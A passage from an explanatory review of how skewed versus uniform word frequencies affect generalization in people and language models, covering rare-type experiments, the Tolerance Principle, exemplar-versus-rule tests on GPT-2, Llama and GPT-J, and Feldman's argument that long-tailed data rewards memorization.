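Guessing would give an average of 3.5 out of 7, so the skewed groups may have learned very little. The balanced group did best on familiar scenes, such as a teacher entering a classroom (95% correct), and only slightly better than chance on several others. Kaleta reports significant differences among the groups overall, but no direct test of balanced against skewed input. The standard deviation printed for the balanced group (3.49) is impossible, since scores between 0 and 7 with an average of 5.0 cannot vary that much. The averages agree with the scores on individual questions, so the direction of the result is probably right, but its reliability is hard to judge.

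The results may disagree because students in language classes expect rules. A learner testing a rule gets more from five different verbs than from one verb repeated, while a learner building on a familiar example may need the repetition. The Esperanto study fits this explanation, since balanced input worked better when learners had been told the rule and skewed input worked better when they had not. Age alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Goldberg and colleagues found that skewed input worked better for English-speaking adults as well as for children.

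### More types, or more rare types?

Learners also tend to extend a pattern further if they have met it with a larger number of different words. Pankratz, Culbertson and Kirby (2025), in *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It*, list experiments that found this for word order, suffixes and patterns of repeated syllables. Gómez showed this in 2002 for patterns in which the first and third elements go together whatever comes between them, like *is* and *-ing* in "is walking" and "is singing". She attributed this to the constant parts standing out more when the middle varies more.

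Most earlier experiments varied either the skew of the input, with the number of types fixed, or the number of types, with all types equally frequent. Pankratz and colleagues noticed that in both kinds of experiment, the input that led to more generalization contained more rare types. In the experiments on type count, this was because adding types to a fixed number of training sentences makes each type rarer. They proposed that people prefer to extend the pattern they have seen with more rare types.

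To test this, they taught people an artificial language with two plural suffixes, *-mo* and *-ni*. Each suffix had its own stems, as in *shoofmo* and *puthni*, and each plural went with a picture of two objects. Participants saw each suffix 24 times in each of three blocks, with one of these distributions of stems:

| Distribution | Times each stem appeared per block |
|---|---|
| Skew4 | 14, 6, 3, 1 |
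| Unif4 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Unif8 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

One group learned a Skew4 suffix and a Unif4 suffix, and the other learned a Unif4 suffix and a Unif8 suffix. Everyone then chose a suffix for eight new stems. If rare types encourage generalization, the first group should prefer the Skew4 suffix and the second should prefer the Unif8 suffix.

The planned analysis of all 100 participants found no clear preference for the predicted suffix. The estimate was that a typical participant chose it about 53% of the time, with a 95% interval from 47% to 59%. The preference was somewhat clearer among the 77 people who made no mistakes on familiar stems, at 56% (interval from 50% to 63%), or about half a stem more than the four out of eight expected by chance. The researchers had planned a separate analysis of people with at least 75% accuracy, but 95 of the 100 met that standard, so they raised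 it to 100% after seeing the data. The slight preference they report is therefore plausible but not yet well established.

People were also, if anything, more accurate on rare stems than on common ones, although studies of word learning usually find the opposite. Pankratz and colleagues suggest that participants memorized the stems of the easier suffix and used the other suffix for everything else. The four equally frequent stems of Unif4 would be the easiest to memorize, and participants would then get the other suffix's rare stems right without having learned them. This strategy would be a default rule with stored exceptions, much like the RULEX model of category learning. If so, the items a learner fails to store help determine which rule the learner generalizes.

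### The Tolerance Principle and Baayen's productivity

Linguists call a rule **productive** if speakers readily apply it to new words. The **Tolerance Principle**, which Yang proposed, predicts this from type counts alone. If a rule could apply to $N$ words that a learner knows, it is productive as long as the number of exceptions $e$ is small enough:

$$e \le \frac{N}{\ln N}$$

For 100 words the limit is 21.7, so a learner who knows the past tenses of 100 verbs can still treat *-ed* as the rule if no more than 21 are irregular. The share of exceptions the principle allows falls as vocabulary grows, from 4 in 10 words to 144 in 1,000. Unlike in RULEX, token frequency makes no difference, so *went* counts as one exception however often the learner hears it.

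In the plural experiment, the first group learned eight stems, for which the Tolerance Principle sets a limit of 3.8 exceptions. Each suffix had four exceptions, the stems that took the other suffix, so neither should be productive. The second group learned 12 stems, for which the limit is 4.8. The Unif8 suffix had four exceptions and should be productive, while the Unif4 suffix had eight and should not. The principle therefore predicts a preference only in the second group.

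Baayen's measure of productivity is the number of types that appear exactly once in a sample, divided by the total number of tokens. It estimates how fast new types are appearing. If half of the words with a suffix in a text appear only once, the next word with that suffix has a good chance of being new. After one block of training, the measure was 1/24 (about 0.04) for Skew4 and zero for the other two distributions. But each block repeated the same list, so by the end every stem had appeared at least three times and all three scores were zero. Pankratz and colleagues agree with Baayen that rare words are important, but they also count words that appear two or three times, or slightly more, as rare.

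To compare the explanations, they simulated learners with an **urn model**. Each simulated learner has one urn per suffix and adds a token to it for every word it sees with that suffix. For a new stem, the learner adds extra tokens to the count for the urn it prefers, then picks an urn with probability proportional to its total. If two urns hold 72 tokens each and the preferred one gets 45 extra, the learner picks that suffix with a probability of 117/189, or 62%. The simulated learners differed in their basis for preferring an urn. The table shows which suffix each basis favours, with Baayen's measure added for comparison.

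| Basis for preference | Skew4 or Unif4 | Unif4 or Unif8 |
|---|---|---|
| More types | Neither | Unif8 |
| Tolerance Principle | Neither | Unif8 |
| Most common stem has the highest frequency | Skew4 | Unif4 |
| Stems are easiest to predict (lowest entropy) | Skew4 | Unif4 |
| More rare types | Skew4 | Unif8 |
| Baayen's productivity, after all three blocks | Neither | Neither |

Only a preference for rare types would lead people in both groups to favour the predicted suffix. This supports the rare-types account only if both groups really favoured that suffix, which the results leave uncertain. The estimated difference between the groups was close to zero, but its interval was wide enough to allow a preference in one group and none in the other, as the Tolerance Principle predicts.

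Comparing Skew4 directly with Unif8 would be a more demanding test. The simulated learners first compare how many stems have appeared once, then how many have appeared twice, and so on. With the stem frequencies from one block, they would choose Skew4 because of a single stem, even though eight stems in Unif8 appear three times or fewer, compared with only two in Skew4. People might not do the same.

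### Why rare words might suggest a general rule

Pankratz and colleagues also explain why a preference for rare types would be reasonable. If learners think they have already met every word that takes a suffix, a new word probably takes the other one. If they expect more such words, the suffix is a better guess. Rare words suggest more to come, because a learner who has barely met some words could easily have missed others.

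If you drew 24 words at random from each distribution, at least one stem would be missing about 39% of the time for Skew4 and 30% for Unif8, but only 0.4% for Unif4. So a learner who has seen a sample like Unif4 has good reason to think it includes every stem. With 72 draws, the chance of a missing stem falls to about 5% for Skew4 and close to zero for the others.

The researchers' Bayesian model applies the same reasoning to stems the learner has never seen. It assumes that one, two or five such stems exist, estimates how common each might be and simulates 8,000 samples to see how often at least one is missing. The model favours the Skew4 and Unif8 suffixes after 24 words, but this preference nearly disappears by 72, the number of words participants saw with each suffix. This would explain why the participants' own preference was so weak. The model also predicts that people would show a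 stronger preference after less training, which would be fairly easy to test.

However, the urn model and the Bayesian model define rarity differently. In the urn model, a word only has to be rarer than the words that take the other suffix. In the Bayesian model, the number of times it appears also matters, because more data make unseen words less likely. Pankratz and colleagues do not settle which definition is right.

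If they are right about rare words, productive rules would tend to stay productive. When a speaker applies a rule to a new word, other people will hear the resulting form only rarely, and hearing it makes them more likely to extend the rule themselves. This might help explain why languages keep their long tails of rare words, but not why word frequencies are skewed in the first place, since Unif8 encourages generalization in the same way.

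### Word boundaries, visual sequences and grammatical categories

Before learners can apply rules to words, they have to find the words in continuous speech. They can do this partly by tracking which syllables follow which, because the next syllable is easier to predict inside a word than at the end of one. Experiments usually make all the words equally frequent, so learners hear every word follow every other. Kurumada, Meylan and Frank found in two kinds of test that Zipfian input helped adults find the words, although most pairs of words in a Zipfian language are rare, which might be expected to make the boundaries harder to find.

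The same advantage appears with pictures. In *Visual Statistical Learning Is Facilitated in Zipfian Distributions*, Lavi-Rotbain and Arnon tested whether children and adults could pick out recurring groups of three pictures in a sequence. Both did better when the groups had Zipfian frequencies than when all the groups were equally frequent. They did better on the rare groups too, so extra practice with the common ones can't explain the whole effect.

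*Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* discusses several possible reasons why skewed input might help learners. Skewed input is easier to predict, which may free up attention. Common words can help learners pick out the words next to them, as infants do with their own names. Rare items may also stand out more against common ones. These effects would all help people find and remember units that were in the input, which is different from applying a rule to something new.

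In *The Effect of Zipfian Frequency Variations on Category Formation*, Schuler, Reeder and colleagues (2017) tested whether adults would extend grammatical categories to new combinations of words. The adults heard 234 sentences of nonsense words, each built around an A-word, an X-word and a B-word. Three of the X-words appeared 18, 66 and 132 times, in sentences that covered half of the possible combinations. The 15 people in the analysis then rated sentences from 1 to 5 by how sure they were that each came from the language. New grammatical sentences scored 3.52, almost the same as familiar ones (3.54), while ungrammatical sentences scored 2.71. People gave lower ratings overall to sentences with the rarest of the three X-words, but they extended that word to new combinations as readily as the more common ones.

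A fourth X-word also appeared 18 times, but always between the same A-word and the same B-word. Its familiar combination scored 3.77 and its new ones 3.18. The rarest of the other three words was just as frequent but had appeared in six combinations, so people's caution about the fourth word's new combinations must have come from its narrow range of contexts. In a second experiment, the first three X-words each appeared with only two of the three A-words and two of the three B-words. New sentences with those words scored 3.63, lower than the 3.96 for familiar ones, and again the size of the gap did not depend on how common the word was.

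Using words of balanced frequency, Reeder, Newport and Aslin had already found in *From shared contexts to syntactic categories* that consistent gaps in the input make people more cautious about generalizing. The two studies suggest that coverage matters more than skew for this kind of learning. *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language* (2024) lists grammatical categories among the things people learn better from skewed input. The study by Schuler and colleagues shows that people can still form categories when one word is about seven times as common as another, a much smaller range than in a real language. It had no group with equally frequent words, so it can't show that skew improves learning.

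Skew can also slow learning, because rare items take longer to turn up. Someone who draws words at random needs about 8 draws on average to see all four stems under Unif4, but about 26 under Skew4. This delay matters if learners have to memorize each item or see a wide range of examples before they can generalize. Skewed input may also make a pattern harder to produce. Kaleta reports that Nakamura taught adults a construction from Samoan and found that those with skewed input were worse at producing it.

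## Tests that tell rules from stored examples in neural networks

Psychologists have little control over what people saw before an experiment, but researchers who study neural networks can choose every training example, remove some and train again, or search the training text for a particular word. They have used these methods to test whether networks learn rules or compare new cases with stored ones. Many of the networks seem to generalize by similarity, but some of the tests can misclassify a learner.

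### Partial exposure

Dasgupta and colleagues adapted a test from research on category learning. Suppose green objects are called *dax* and purple ones *fep*, whatever their shape. The learner sees no green circles in training and then has to name one. The test has three versions, which differ in what other objects the learner sees in training.

| Condition | Green diamond | Purple diamond | Purple circle | Green circle |
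|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | dax | not shown | fep | test |
| Zero shot | dax | fep | not shown | test |
| Partial exposure | dax | fep | fep | test |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows which feature is easier for the learner to use. People tend to name objects by shape and would probably say "fep". In the zero-shot condition, the learner has not seen circles before. A rule learner says "dax" because the object is green. An exemplar learner also says "dax", because the green circle shares its colour with the green diamond and shares nothing with the purple one.

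Partial exposure separates the two kinds of learner. The learner has now seen a green diamond named "dax", and a purple diamond and a purple circle both named "fep", so shape cannot decide the name. A rule learner still calls the green circle "dax". An exemplar learner is roughly undecided, because the green circle matches the green diamond in colour and the purple circle in shape. The purple diamond shows that shape is irrelevant, but it hardly affects the exemplar learner's comparison because it shares no feature with the green circle.

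Dasgupta and colleagues turn this into a score, **EvR** (exemplar versus rule), using accuracy on the combination missing from training:

$$\text{EvR} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{zero shot}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{partial exposure}}$$

A rule learner scores 0. An exemplar learner that is always right in the zero-shot condition and guesses after partial exposure scores 0.5.

The score also depends on how often each object appears. Suppose each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.12, about the value Nosofsky found for people learning two clubs. If every training object appears equally often, the generalized context model answers "dax" with a probability of 0.89 in the zero-shot condition and 0.47 after partial exposure, for a score of 0.42. But Dasgupta and colleagues keep the two categories the same size, so green diamonds make up half the data. This raises the probability after partial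 exposure to 0.64 and lowers the score to 0.25, although the learner generalizes in the same way.

The researchers first checked the score on models whose workings they understood, using points scattered around four centres in a plane. A linear classifier, which can only separate categories with a straight line, scored zero. Letting it use the product of the two features raised its score, and a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero lowered it again. Gaussian processes, which predict from similarity to the training points, scored high, and they scored higher when similarity fell faster with distance. Neural networks scored in between, and wider networks scored higher than the narrowest one.

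They then trained a small network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant feature was whether the review contained the word "film". Accuracy was 84% in the zero-shot condition and 30.1% after partial exposure, which gives a score of 0.54. But an undecided learner would have got about 50% after partial exposure, so similarity alone does not explain the 30.1%. In the cue-conflict condition the network was right only 19.7% of the time, which means the word "film" was much easier for it to learn than the sentiment of the review. Its preference for the word probably explains part of the high score.

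Dasgupta and colleagues made a better comparison using photographs of celebrities. They trained image networks of various sizes on six pairs of features, such as being male and having blond hair. The score tended to rise with the network's preference for the irrelevant feature, but their analysis still gave a positive score for pairs with no such preference. Network size made no difference.

These networks could do better with fewer kinds of example. In one task, a network had to tell men from women after training on data with no blond men. It classified 60.2% of blond men correctly when the training data included blond women, and 75.1% when it didn't. A network trained without blond women could already classify them correctly, so adding them didn't require a different way of telling men from women. Adding them seems to have led the network to associate blond hair with women.

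The correlation between the irrelevant feature and the category is 0.58 under partial exposure, but sensitivity to this correlation may not be enough to explain the network's behavior. The correlation is a single number calculated from four counts, so very different data can produce the same value. Both rows below describe 400 training objects.

| Data | Green diamonds | Green circles | Purple diamonds | Purple circles | Correlation |
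|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial exposure | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.58 |
| Alternative | 150 | 50 | 35 | 165 | 0.58 |

Image networks trained on data like the second row did nearly as well on the combination that corresponds to green circles as in the zero-shot condition. So we can't predict from the correlation how a network will treat that combination. However, the comparison doesn't isolate a bias towards exemplars. The second data set includes 50 green circles and the first has none, so coverage might explain the whole difference.

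### Removing similar cases

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, removed many more combinations from the training data, all from the same region. They reasoned that a model that has learned to add should be able to answer a sum without having seen others close to it. If the model instead compares new sums with stored ones, which they call case-based reasoning, removing the nearby sums should make it less accurate.

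Researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the 10,000 possible sums, it got all the others right. They then trained the model on every sum except a square of 441, those in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. It answered correctly near the edges of the square and failed in the middle.

The same kind of hole appeared in four other tasks:

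- addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112
- addition in base 9
- calculating $a + 2b + 3$
- working out how many chickens and rabbits are on a farm from the number of heads and legs

The holes moved when the researchers moved the square, and accuracy fell as the square grew. In ordinary addition, a square with sides of 10 left no hole, presumably because every missing sum was close to a sum in the training data.

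The model had seen every number in the square, paired with numbers outside it. Removing the square also made those numbers somewhat rarer in training, but the model still failed on the square when Hu and colleagues repeated examples to even out the frequencies. Poor coverage therefore explains the failure better than skew does.

Training the model to write out its working digit by digit changed which sums it got wrong. It could now answer 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The second sum requires adding 4 + 4 and a carried 1 in the tens column, and every sum with that step was in the square left out of training. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model recited steps it had seen and had not learned a rule. But they accept that rule-based addition needs some memorized facts, and they count a method as rule-based if a training set of reasonable size can easily cover those facts. There are only 200 ways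 to add two digits with or without a carry, so by that standard the model might have learned the right procedure but lacked some of the facts it needed.

The results for larger models are harder to interpret. Llama-2-7B learned base-9 addition from scratch and got 30.2% of the sums in the missing square right, compared with 92% when the missing sums were random. GPT-3.5, which had already learned from a large amount of text, got 97.5% right inside the square and 99.98% with random removal. Its square was 300 numbers wide, so the sums in the middle were about 150 steps from the nearest training example. Hu and colleagues suggest that stronger models can use more distant cases. This may be true, but if a case 150 steps away counts as similar, it is unclear what result would show that a model had learned the rule.

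A pretrained Llama-2-7B showed no hole in base-9 addition, but one appeared when the researchers replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I. Addition follows the same procedure with any symbols, so pretraining had probably given the model something tied to ordinary digits. After learning the base-9 task, the model also did worse on longer numbers, getting 91.9% of four-digit sums right but only 51.5% of six-digit sums.

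A more general problem with the test is that removing the square changes the training data and therefore produces a different network. Hu and colleagues also trained five small transformers on addition modulo 59, in a setup where other researchers had examined the circuits and found that networks represent numbers as angles and add them by trigonometry. These networks can get every unseen sum right when a random 20% of the sums are missing, but they had holes when a square of about 8% was missing. A hole shows that the network did not learn a rule that works inside the square, but not that a network trained with better coverage would fail to learn one or would rely on stored sums for its correct answers.

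Despite the holes, a transformer can follow a rule it has been given. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues put a program for addition in the input and trained GPT-3.5 to recite and carry out each step. After 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits, it got over 95% of twelve-digit sums right. The model needed much less from its training data when it did not have to discover the procedure.

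### Fitting psychological models to a language model

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) compared how well rule and exemplar models from psychology predicted a language model's answers, without changing its training data. They studied how English turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives ending in *-ish* take *-ness*, as in *selfishness*, and those ending in *-able* mostly take *-ity*, as in *availability*. Adjectives ending in *-ive* and *-ous* are much less consistent. Rule and exemplar models give the same answers for the regular endings, so the variable endings are better for telling the models apart.

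The researchers chose GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, because its training text is public. They fitted two models, the generalized context model and the Minimal Generalization Learner, to the adjectives and nouns in that text. The Minimal Generalization Learner learns rules such as "add *-ity* after *-tive*" and favors the most reliable ones. Each model had one version that counted types and one that counted tokens. The test used 50 invented adjectives for each ending. The table shows how often each model agreed with GPT-J.

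| Ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| *-ous* | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The exemplar model that counted tokens did best on both variable endings. For the invented word *pepulative*, both versions of the rule model predicted *-ity*, the usual ending after *-tive*. The exemplar model that counted types also predicted *-ity*, since more of the similar words take it. But *manipulativeness* appears 1,544 times in the training text and *manipulativity* only 26 times, so the exemplar model that counted tokens predicted *-ness*, as did GPT-J.

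Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J does not use rules for these words, but the agreement scores alone are too weak to establish this. With only two suffixes to choose from, random guesses would agree with GPT-J half of the time, and the best model, an exemplar model, agreed about 70% of the time. For *-ive*, its lead over the rule model that counted tokens was 2.6 percentage points and not statistically significant. At most, the scores show that this exemplar model matched GPT-J more closely than this rule model did.

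Their second argument is about real words. GPT-J's confidence was higher for nouns that appeared more than 100 times in the training text than for those that appeared 10 times or fewer. If the model applied a rule to regular words and stored only the exceptions, its confidence in regular nouns should not depend on how common they are. The difference appeared for all ten adjective endings the researchers examined, including very regular ones such as *-less*, and was larger for endings where *-ity* and *-ness* compete more.

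This is good evidence that GPT-J stores many regular nouns, but weaker evidence about how it handles new ones. A language model's training rewards it for giving common words higher probabilities, so a model could learn a rule and still store the common words that follow it. People may do this too. Houghton and Kapatsinski cite a 1986 study which found that speakers retrieve common regular forms whole.

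Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 English speakers to choose between the nouns for each invented adjective. The table compares the majority choice with the output of the exemplar models and two language models.

| Ending | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 100% | 100% | 89% | 96% |
| *-ish* | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| *-ive* | 76% | 70% | 63% | 44% |
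| *-ous* | 64% | 52% | 50% | 40% |

The exemplar model that counted types matched people best. The rule model also did better counting types than counting tokens, so people seem to give a very common word no more influence over new words than any other word. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-J on the variable endings, although the researchers had to ask GPT-4 directly which noun it preferred, whereas they measured GPT-J's probabilities.

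If GPT-J and GPT-4 generalize from tokens, as the researchers believe, skewed data should affect them more than it affects people. A few very common words could determine which suffix a model gives to new words, even if most of the distinct words it has seen take the other suffix.

Hofmann and colleagues found a related difference between people and GPT-J. People rate a rare word as more familiar if they recognize its parts, as in *precancellation*. GPT-J gave such words slightly lower probabilities than rare words without recognizable parts, probably because they appeared slightly less often in its training text.

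### Memorizers that seem to learn abstractions first

Another approach is to track what a model learns first. Jian and Manning did this in 2026 with the smallest version of GPT-2, comparing the words it predicted after different verbs. Its predictions distinguished verbs of giving, such as *give* and *sell*, from verbs of motion, such as *go* and *walk*, about 50 training steps before they clearly distinguished the verbs within each group. A simple model based on word counts showed the reverse order. Jian and Manning took this as evidence that GPT-2 learns abstract classes first.

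Houghton and Kapatsinski found that learners with no abstract classes can show the same order. Their simulated learners keep a separate record of the words that follow each verb, and nothing they learn about one verb affects another. Each learner starts with a number of imaginary observations, $k$, of every word in the vocabulary. After $n$ real observations of a verb, its estimate of the probability that word $t$ comes next is

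$$\hat{P}(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + k}{n + kV}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, which was 1,000 in the simulations. Every word starts with a probability of 0.1%. If $k = 0.001$, seeing a word once raises its probability to about 50%. If $k = 1$, it rises to only 0.2%.

With $k$ at 0.1 or below, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of the simulations. With $k = 1$, differences between classes appeared first in 70% and differences between individual verbs in 17%. None of the learners could form classes at any setting, and they differed only in how strongly they reacted to each observation.

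The order changes because only the criterion for individual verbs requires the differences between them to exceed a fixed size. The criterion for classes is met when verbs are closer to their own class than to the other one, by any amount. When a learner changes its estimates slowly, all the differences are small at first, so it can meet the criterion for classes long before the one for individual verbs.

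GPT-2 may still learn abstractions first, but the order of these two events can't show it. Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that abstract and item-specific knowledge are clearly distinct in a network that stores everything in the same weights. Much of what a model learns about *give* is also true of *sell*, so learning about *give* involves learning about its class.

The simulated learners would fail any test with an unseen verb because they would have no observations of it. Partial exposure and the removal of similar cases both require generalization, so this kind of memorizer would not pass for a rule learner on either test. More capable exemplar learners, which compare new cases with stored ones, are harder to rule out.

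### Phrases that a simple analogy model gets wrong

Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, tested an exemplar learner of that kind on questions such as "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?" Someone who has never heard of a counterfeit scarf might work out the answer from the meanings of the two words, or might remember that a counterfeit watch is still a watch and assume the same about scarves.

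The researchers had people's ratings for 798 phrases, 180 of which never appeared in a large collection of web text. They gave an analogy model the ratings for 279 common phrases and had it predict the rest from up to five similar ones. They compared its predictions with people's ratings using a measure that is 0 when two sets of ratings have the same distribution. On the 180 unseen phrases, the analogy model scored 0.25 and the language model Llama 3 70B scored 0.17, which is closer to people's ratings. The analogy model's errors also explained little of the variation in Llama's errors (12% in the paper's results section, 16% in its conclusion).

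Analogy goes wrong on *homemade money*. Nearly all the homemade things in the analogy model's memory, such as homemade cookies, are what their names suggest, but homemade money isn't money, because money has to come from the right source. Getting this right seems to require combining what *homemade* means with what makes something money.

Ross and colleagues also asked 143 people to answer 96 of these questions by analogy where they could. Participants found an analogy 56% of the time. Their answers were usually close to those of people who had answered freely, but for *homemade money* and *homemade currency* the analogies led them to a quite different conclusion. With no more than 12 ratings per phrase, none of the differences for individual phrases was statistically significant.

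This is reasonable evidence that people don't rely only on analogies between phrases. It is weaker evidence about Llama, because the analogy model had only 279 phrases to draw on, while Llama was trained on an enormous amount of text. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data may explain some of the analogy model's failures. An analogy model with more phrases, or a better measure of similarity, might match both people and Llama more closely.

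### Extending a verb by form or by meaning

Analogy is easier to rule out when the learner has nothing similar to compare with. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and language models the invented verb *blork* in active sentences such as "The egg has always blorked the tomato," then tested them on passive sentences such as "The tomato has always been blorked by the egg." Someone who knows how the English passive works can move the nouns to the right places without knowing what *blork* means.

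In the first experiment, white things (an egg, a sheep, a pearl and milk) blorked red things (a tomato, a lobster, a ruby and blood). No English verb seems to work like this, so there was no obvious meaning to borrow. In the second, buildings blorked vehicles, a pattern that fits only a few uncommon verbs, such as *shelter*. People were about as accurate on passive sentences as on active ones in both experiments, while all the language models did worse on the passives.

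A third experiment, run only on models, used sentences about people blorking drinks, so *blork* could mean something like *drink* or *sip*. Some models now succeeded. BERT did about equally well on active and passive sentences, and Llama 3.2 1B did better on the passives. GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and OLMo 2 1B still did worse on the passives. Wilson and Frank conclude that the successful models treated *blork* like a verb they had already learned, and that this is why they succeeded.

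The people's answers look like rule use, because they could place the nouns without help from meaning, which is irrelevant to where the nouns go. However, Wilson and Frank excluded 16 of the 56 people in the first experiment and 22 of the 62 in the second, mostly because those people had not learned which nouns went where in the active sentences. This was reasonable, since people who have not learned the active pattern have nothing to extend, but the results describe only those who learned it. The largest model had about 2.8 billion weights, so the results may not apply to much larger models.

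### Are rules the right standard for language?

Some linguists think looking for rules in language models is a mistake because human language doesn't have them. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that speakers instead know a vast network of constructions, which range from very specific to quite general and are all sensitive to context, similarity and frequency. For example, "three rest stops ago" makes sense because the pattern *… ago* leads people to interpret a rest stop as a measure of time.

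General rules of language predict the wrong thing in many cases. If *green* described only colour, green tea would have to be green, and a green card would just be a card of that colour. A rule that turns "tell the problem to him" into "tell him the problem" would also produce "explain him the problem", which sounds wrong to most English speakers. In a well-known test, a system that learns the new verb *dax* is supposed to understand "dax twice" immediately. The rule works for "jump twice", but "think twice" means to hesitate.

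If Weissweiler and colleagues are right, a language model that fails to follow a strict rule may be behaving as people do. They cite a survey of 79 natural language processing researchers, in which 87% thought that language models were not good enough at building meanings from parts and 39% thought that explicit symbolic rules were necessary. Weissweiler and colleagues consider rules essential for mathematics, logic and programming languages, and accept that some constructions may be general enough to behave like rules.

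The rules they reject are strict ones that ignore frequency, similarity and context. The study by Hofmann and colleagues, which Weissweiler also co-wrote, uses a more flexible rule model. Its rules apply to particular word endings, and each has a confidence level that depends on how often it holds in the training data. Evidence against strict rules is therefore not necessarily evidence against every rule-based model.

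The experiments with *blork* are harder to reconcile with the view that generalization always depends on similar words and their meanings. Weissweiler and colleagues could reply that the English passive is one of their very general constructions. The passive also has exceptions, as Wilson and Frank note, since nobody says "five dollars is cost by that". If a rule must give the right answer in every case, the passive is a heuristic, though an unusually broad one.

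Whether a test item has a correct answer affects what the test can show. A model that fails on 47 + 48 could have learned a procedure that gives the right answer. But *pepulative* has no correct noun form, and speakers disagree about such words, so a learner that relies on similar words to choose one may have learned all there is to learn.

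## Why a long tail rewards storing rare cases

Much of what learners have to know does not follow from any rule. For example, knowing the capitals of other countries does not help anyone work out the capital of France. In 2019, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that if data have a long tail of such cases, a learner has to store examples it has seen only once to be as accurate as possible on new ones. Theorists had been puzzled that neural networks often fit 95–100% of their training examples, including odd and mislabelled ones, while getting only 50–80% of new cases right. Feldman's argument would explain this pattern.

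### Memorizing a label

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorization by what changes when one example is missing from training. For a training algorithm $A$, a data set $S$ and an example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the score is

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $h$ is the trained network, and $S \setminus i$ is the data set without example $i$. The probabilities account for randomness in training, such as random starting weights. If networks label a photograph correctly 95% of the time when they have trained on it and 20% of the time when they haven't, the photograph's score is 0.75.

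If the learners that saw all 100 sums of two digits had been trained without 7 + 8, the one with the addition procedure would still answer 15, so its score for that sum is 0. The one with a bare table would have no answer, so its score is 1. The one that averages over neighbouring sums would still get 7 + 8 right, so its score for that sum is 0, but it would get 9 + 9 wrong if that sum were left out, so its score there is 1. A low score therefore shows that a learner can do without one particular example, not that it has a rule.

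### What a case seen once is worth

Feldman treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, or kinds of case. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species, close up, in foliage or in flight. All members of a kind have the same label. The learner is not told how common each kind is and may be unable to label a kind reliably until it has trained on an example of it.

After $n$ training examples, some kinds of example will have appeared exactly once. A kind that makes up about $1/n$ of the data is likely to appear again in a test of similar size, but a far rarer one probably won't. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart, because it has seen one example either way.

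Suppose a training set has $n = 100$ examples. Half of the data come from 50 kinds that each have a frequency of 1 in 100, and the other half from 5,000 kinds that each have a frequency of 1 in 10,000. On average, 68 kinds will appear exactly once, about 18.5 from the more common group and 49.5 from the rarer one. A learner that stores all 68 can label an extra 19% of future cases. The more common kinds account for 18.5 percentage points of this, and the rarer kinds add only about 0.5. The learner still has to store both, because it cannot distinguish them when each has appeared only once.

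Feldman's formula for the average value of an example seen once is

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p^2(1-p)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[p\,(1-p)^{n-1}\right]}$$

where $p$ is the frequency of a kind and the averages run over the frequencies that kinds might have. The formula weights each frequency by the chance that a kind that common appears exactly once. In the example above, $\tau_1$ is about 0.0028. Feldman proved that a learner's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least $\tau_1$ for every example seen once that it gets wrong.

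For a Zipf distribution (α = 1) with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and each of these kinds has an average probability of about 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these examples will have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

Uniform data can reward storage too, sometimes more than skewed data. The table applies the same reasoning to 1,000 kinds, showing the average number seen exactly once and the share of future cases that belong to them.

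| Training examples | Uniform: kinds seen once | Uniform: share of future cases | Zipf (α = 1): kinds seen once | Zipf (α = 1): share of future cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 9% | 50 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 368 | 37% | 209 | 12% |
| 5,000 | 34 | 3% | 266 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 172 | 3.5% |

With 1,000 examples, storing the kinds seen once is worth about three times as much under the uniform distribution as under the Zipf distribution. By 10,000 examples, it is worth almost nothing under the uniform distribution, because the learner has seen nearly every kind several times. Under the Zipf distribution, it remains worthwhile over a much wider range of data sizes, because some kinds are always rare enough to have appeared only once.

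Skew alone does not make storage worthwhile, however. Suppose ten kinds make up half of the data and 500,000 equally rare kinds make up the rest. In 1,000 examples, about 500 of the rare kinds will appear once, but storing all of them would help with only 0.05% of future cases. Feldman proved that not storing such examples increases error only negligibly when no kinds have frequencies near $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The benefit of storage therefore depends on how much of the data comes from kinds with frequencies near $1/n$.

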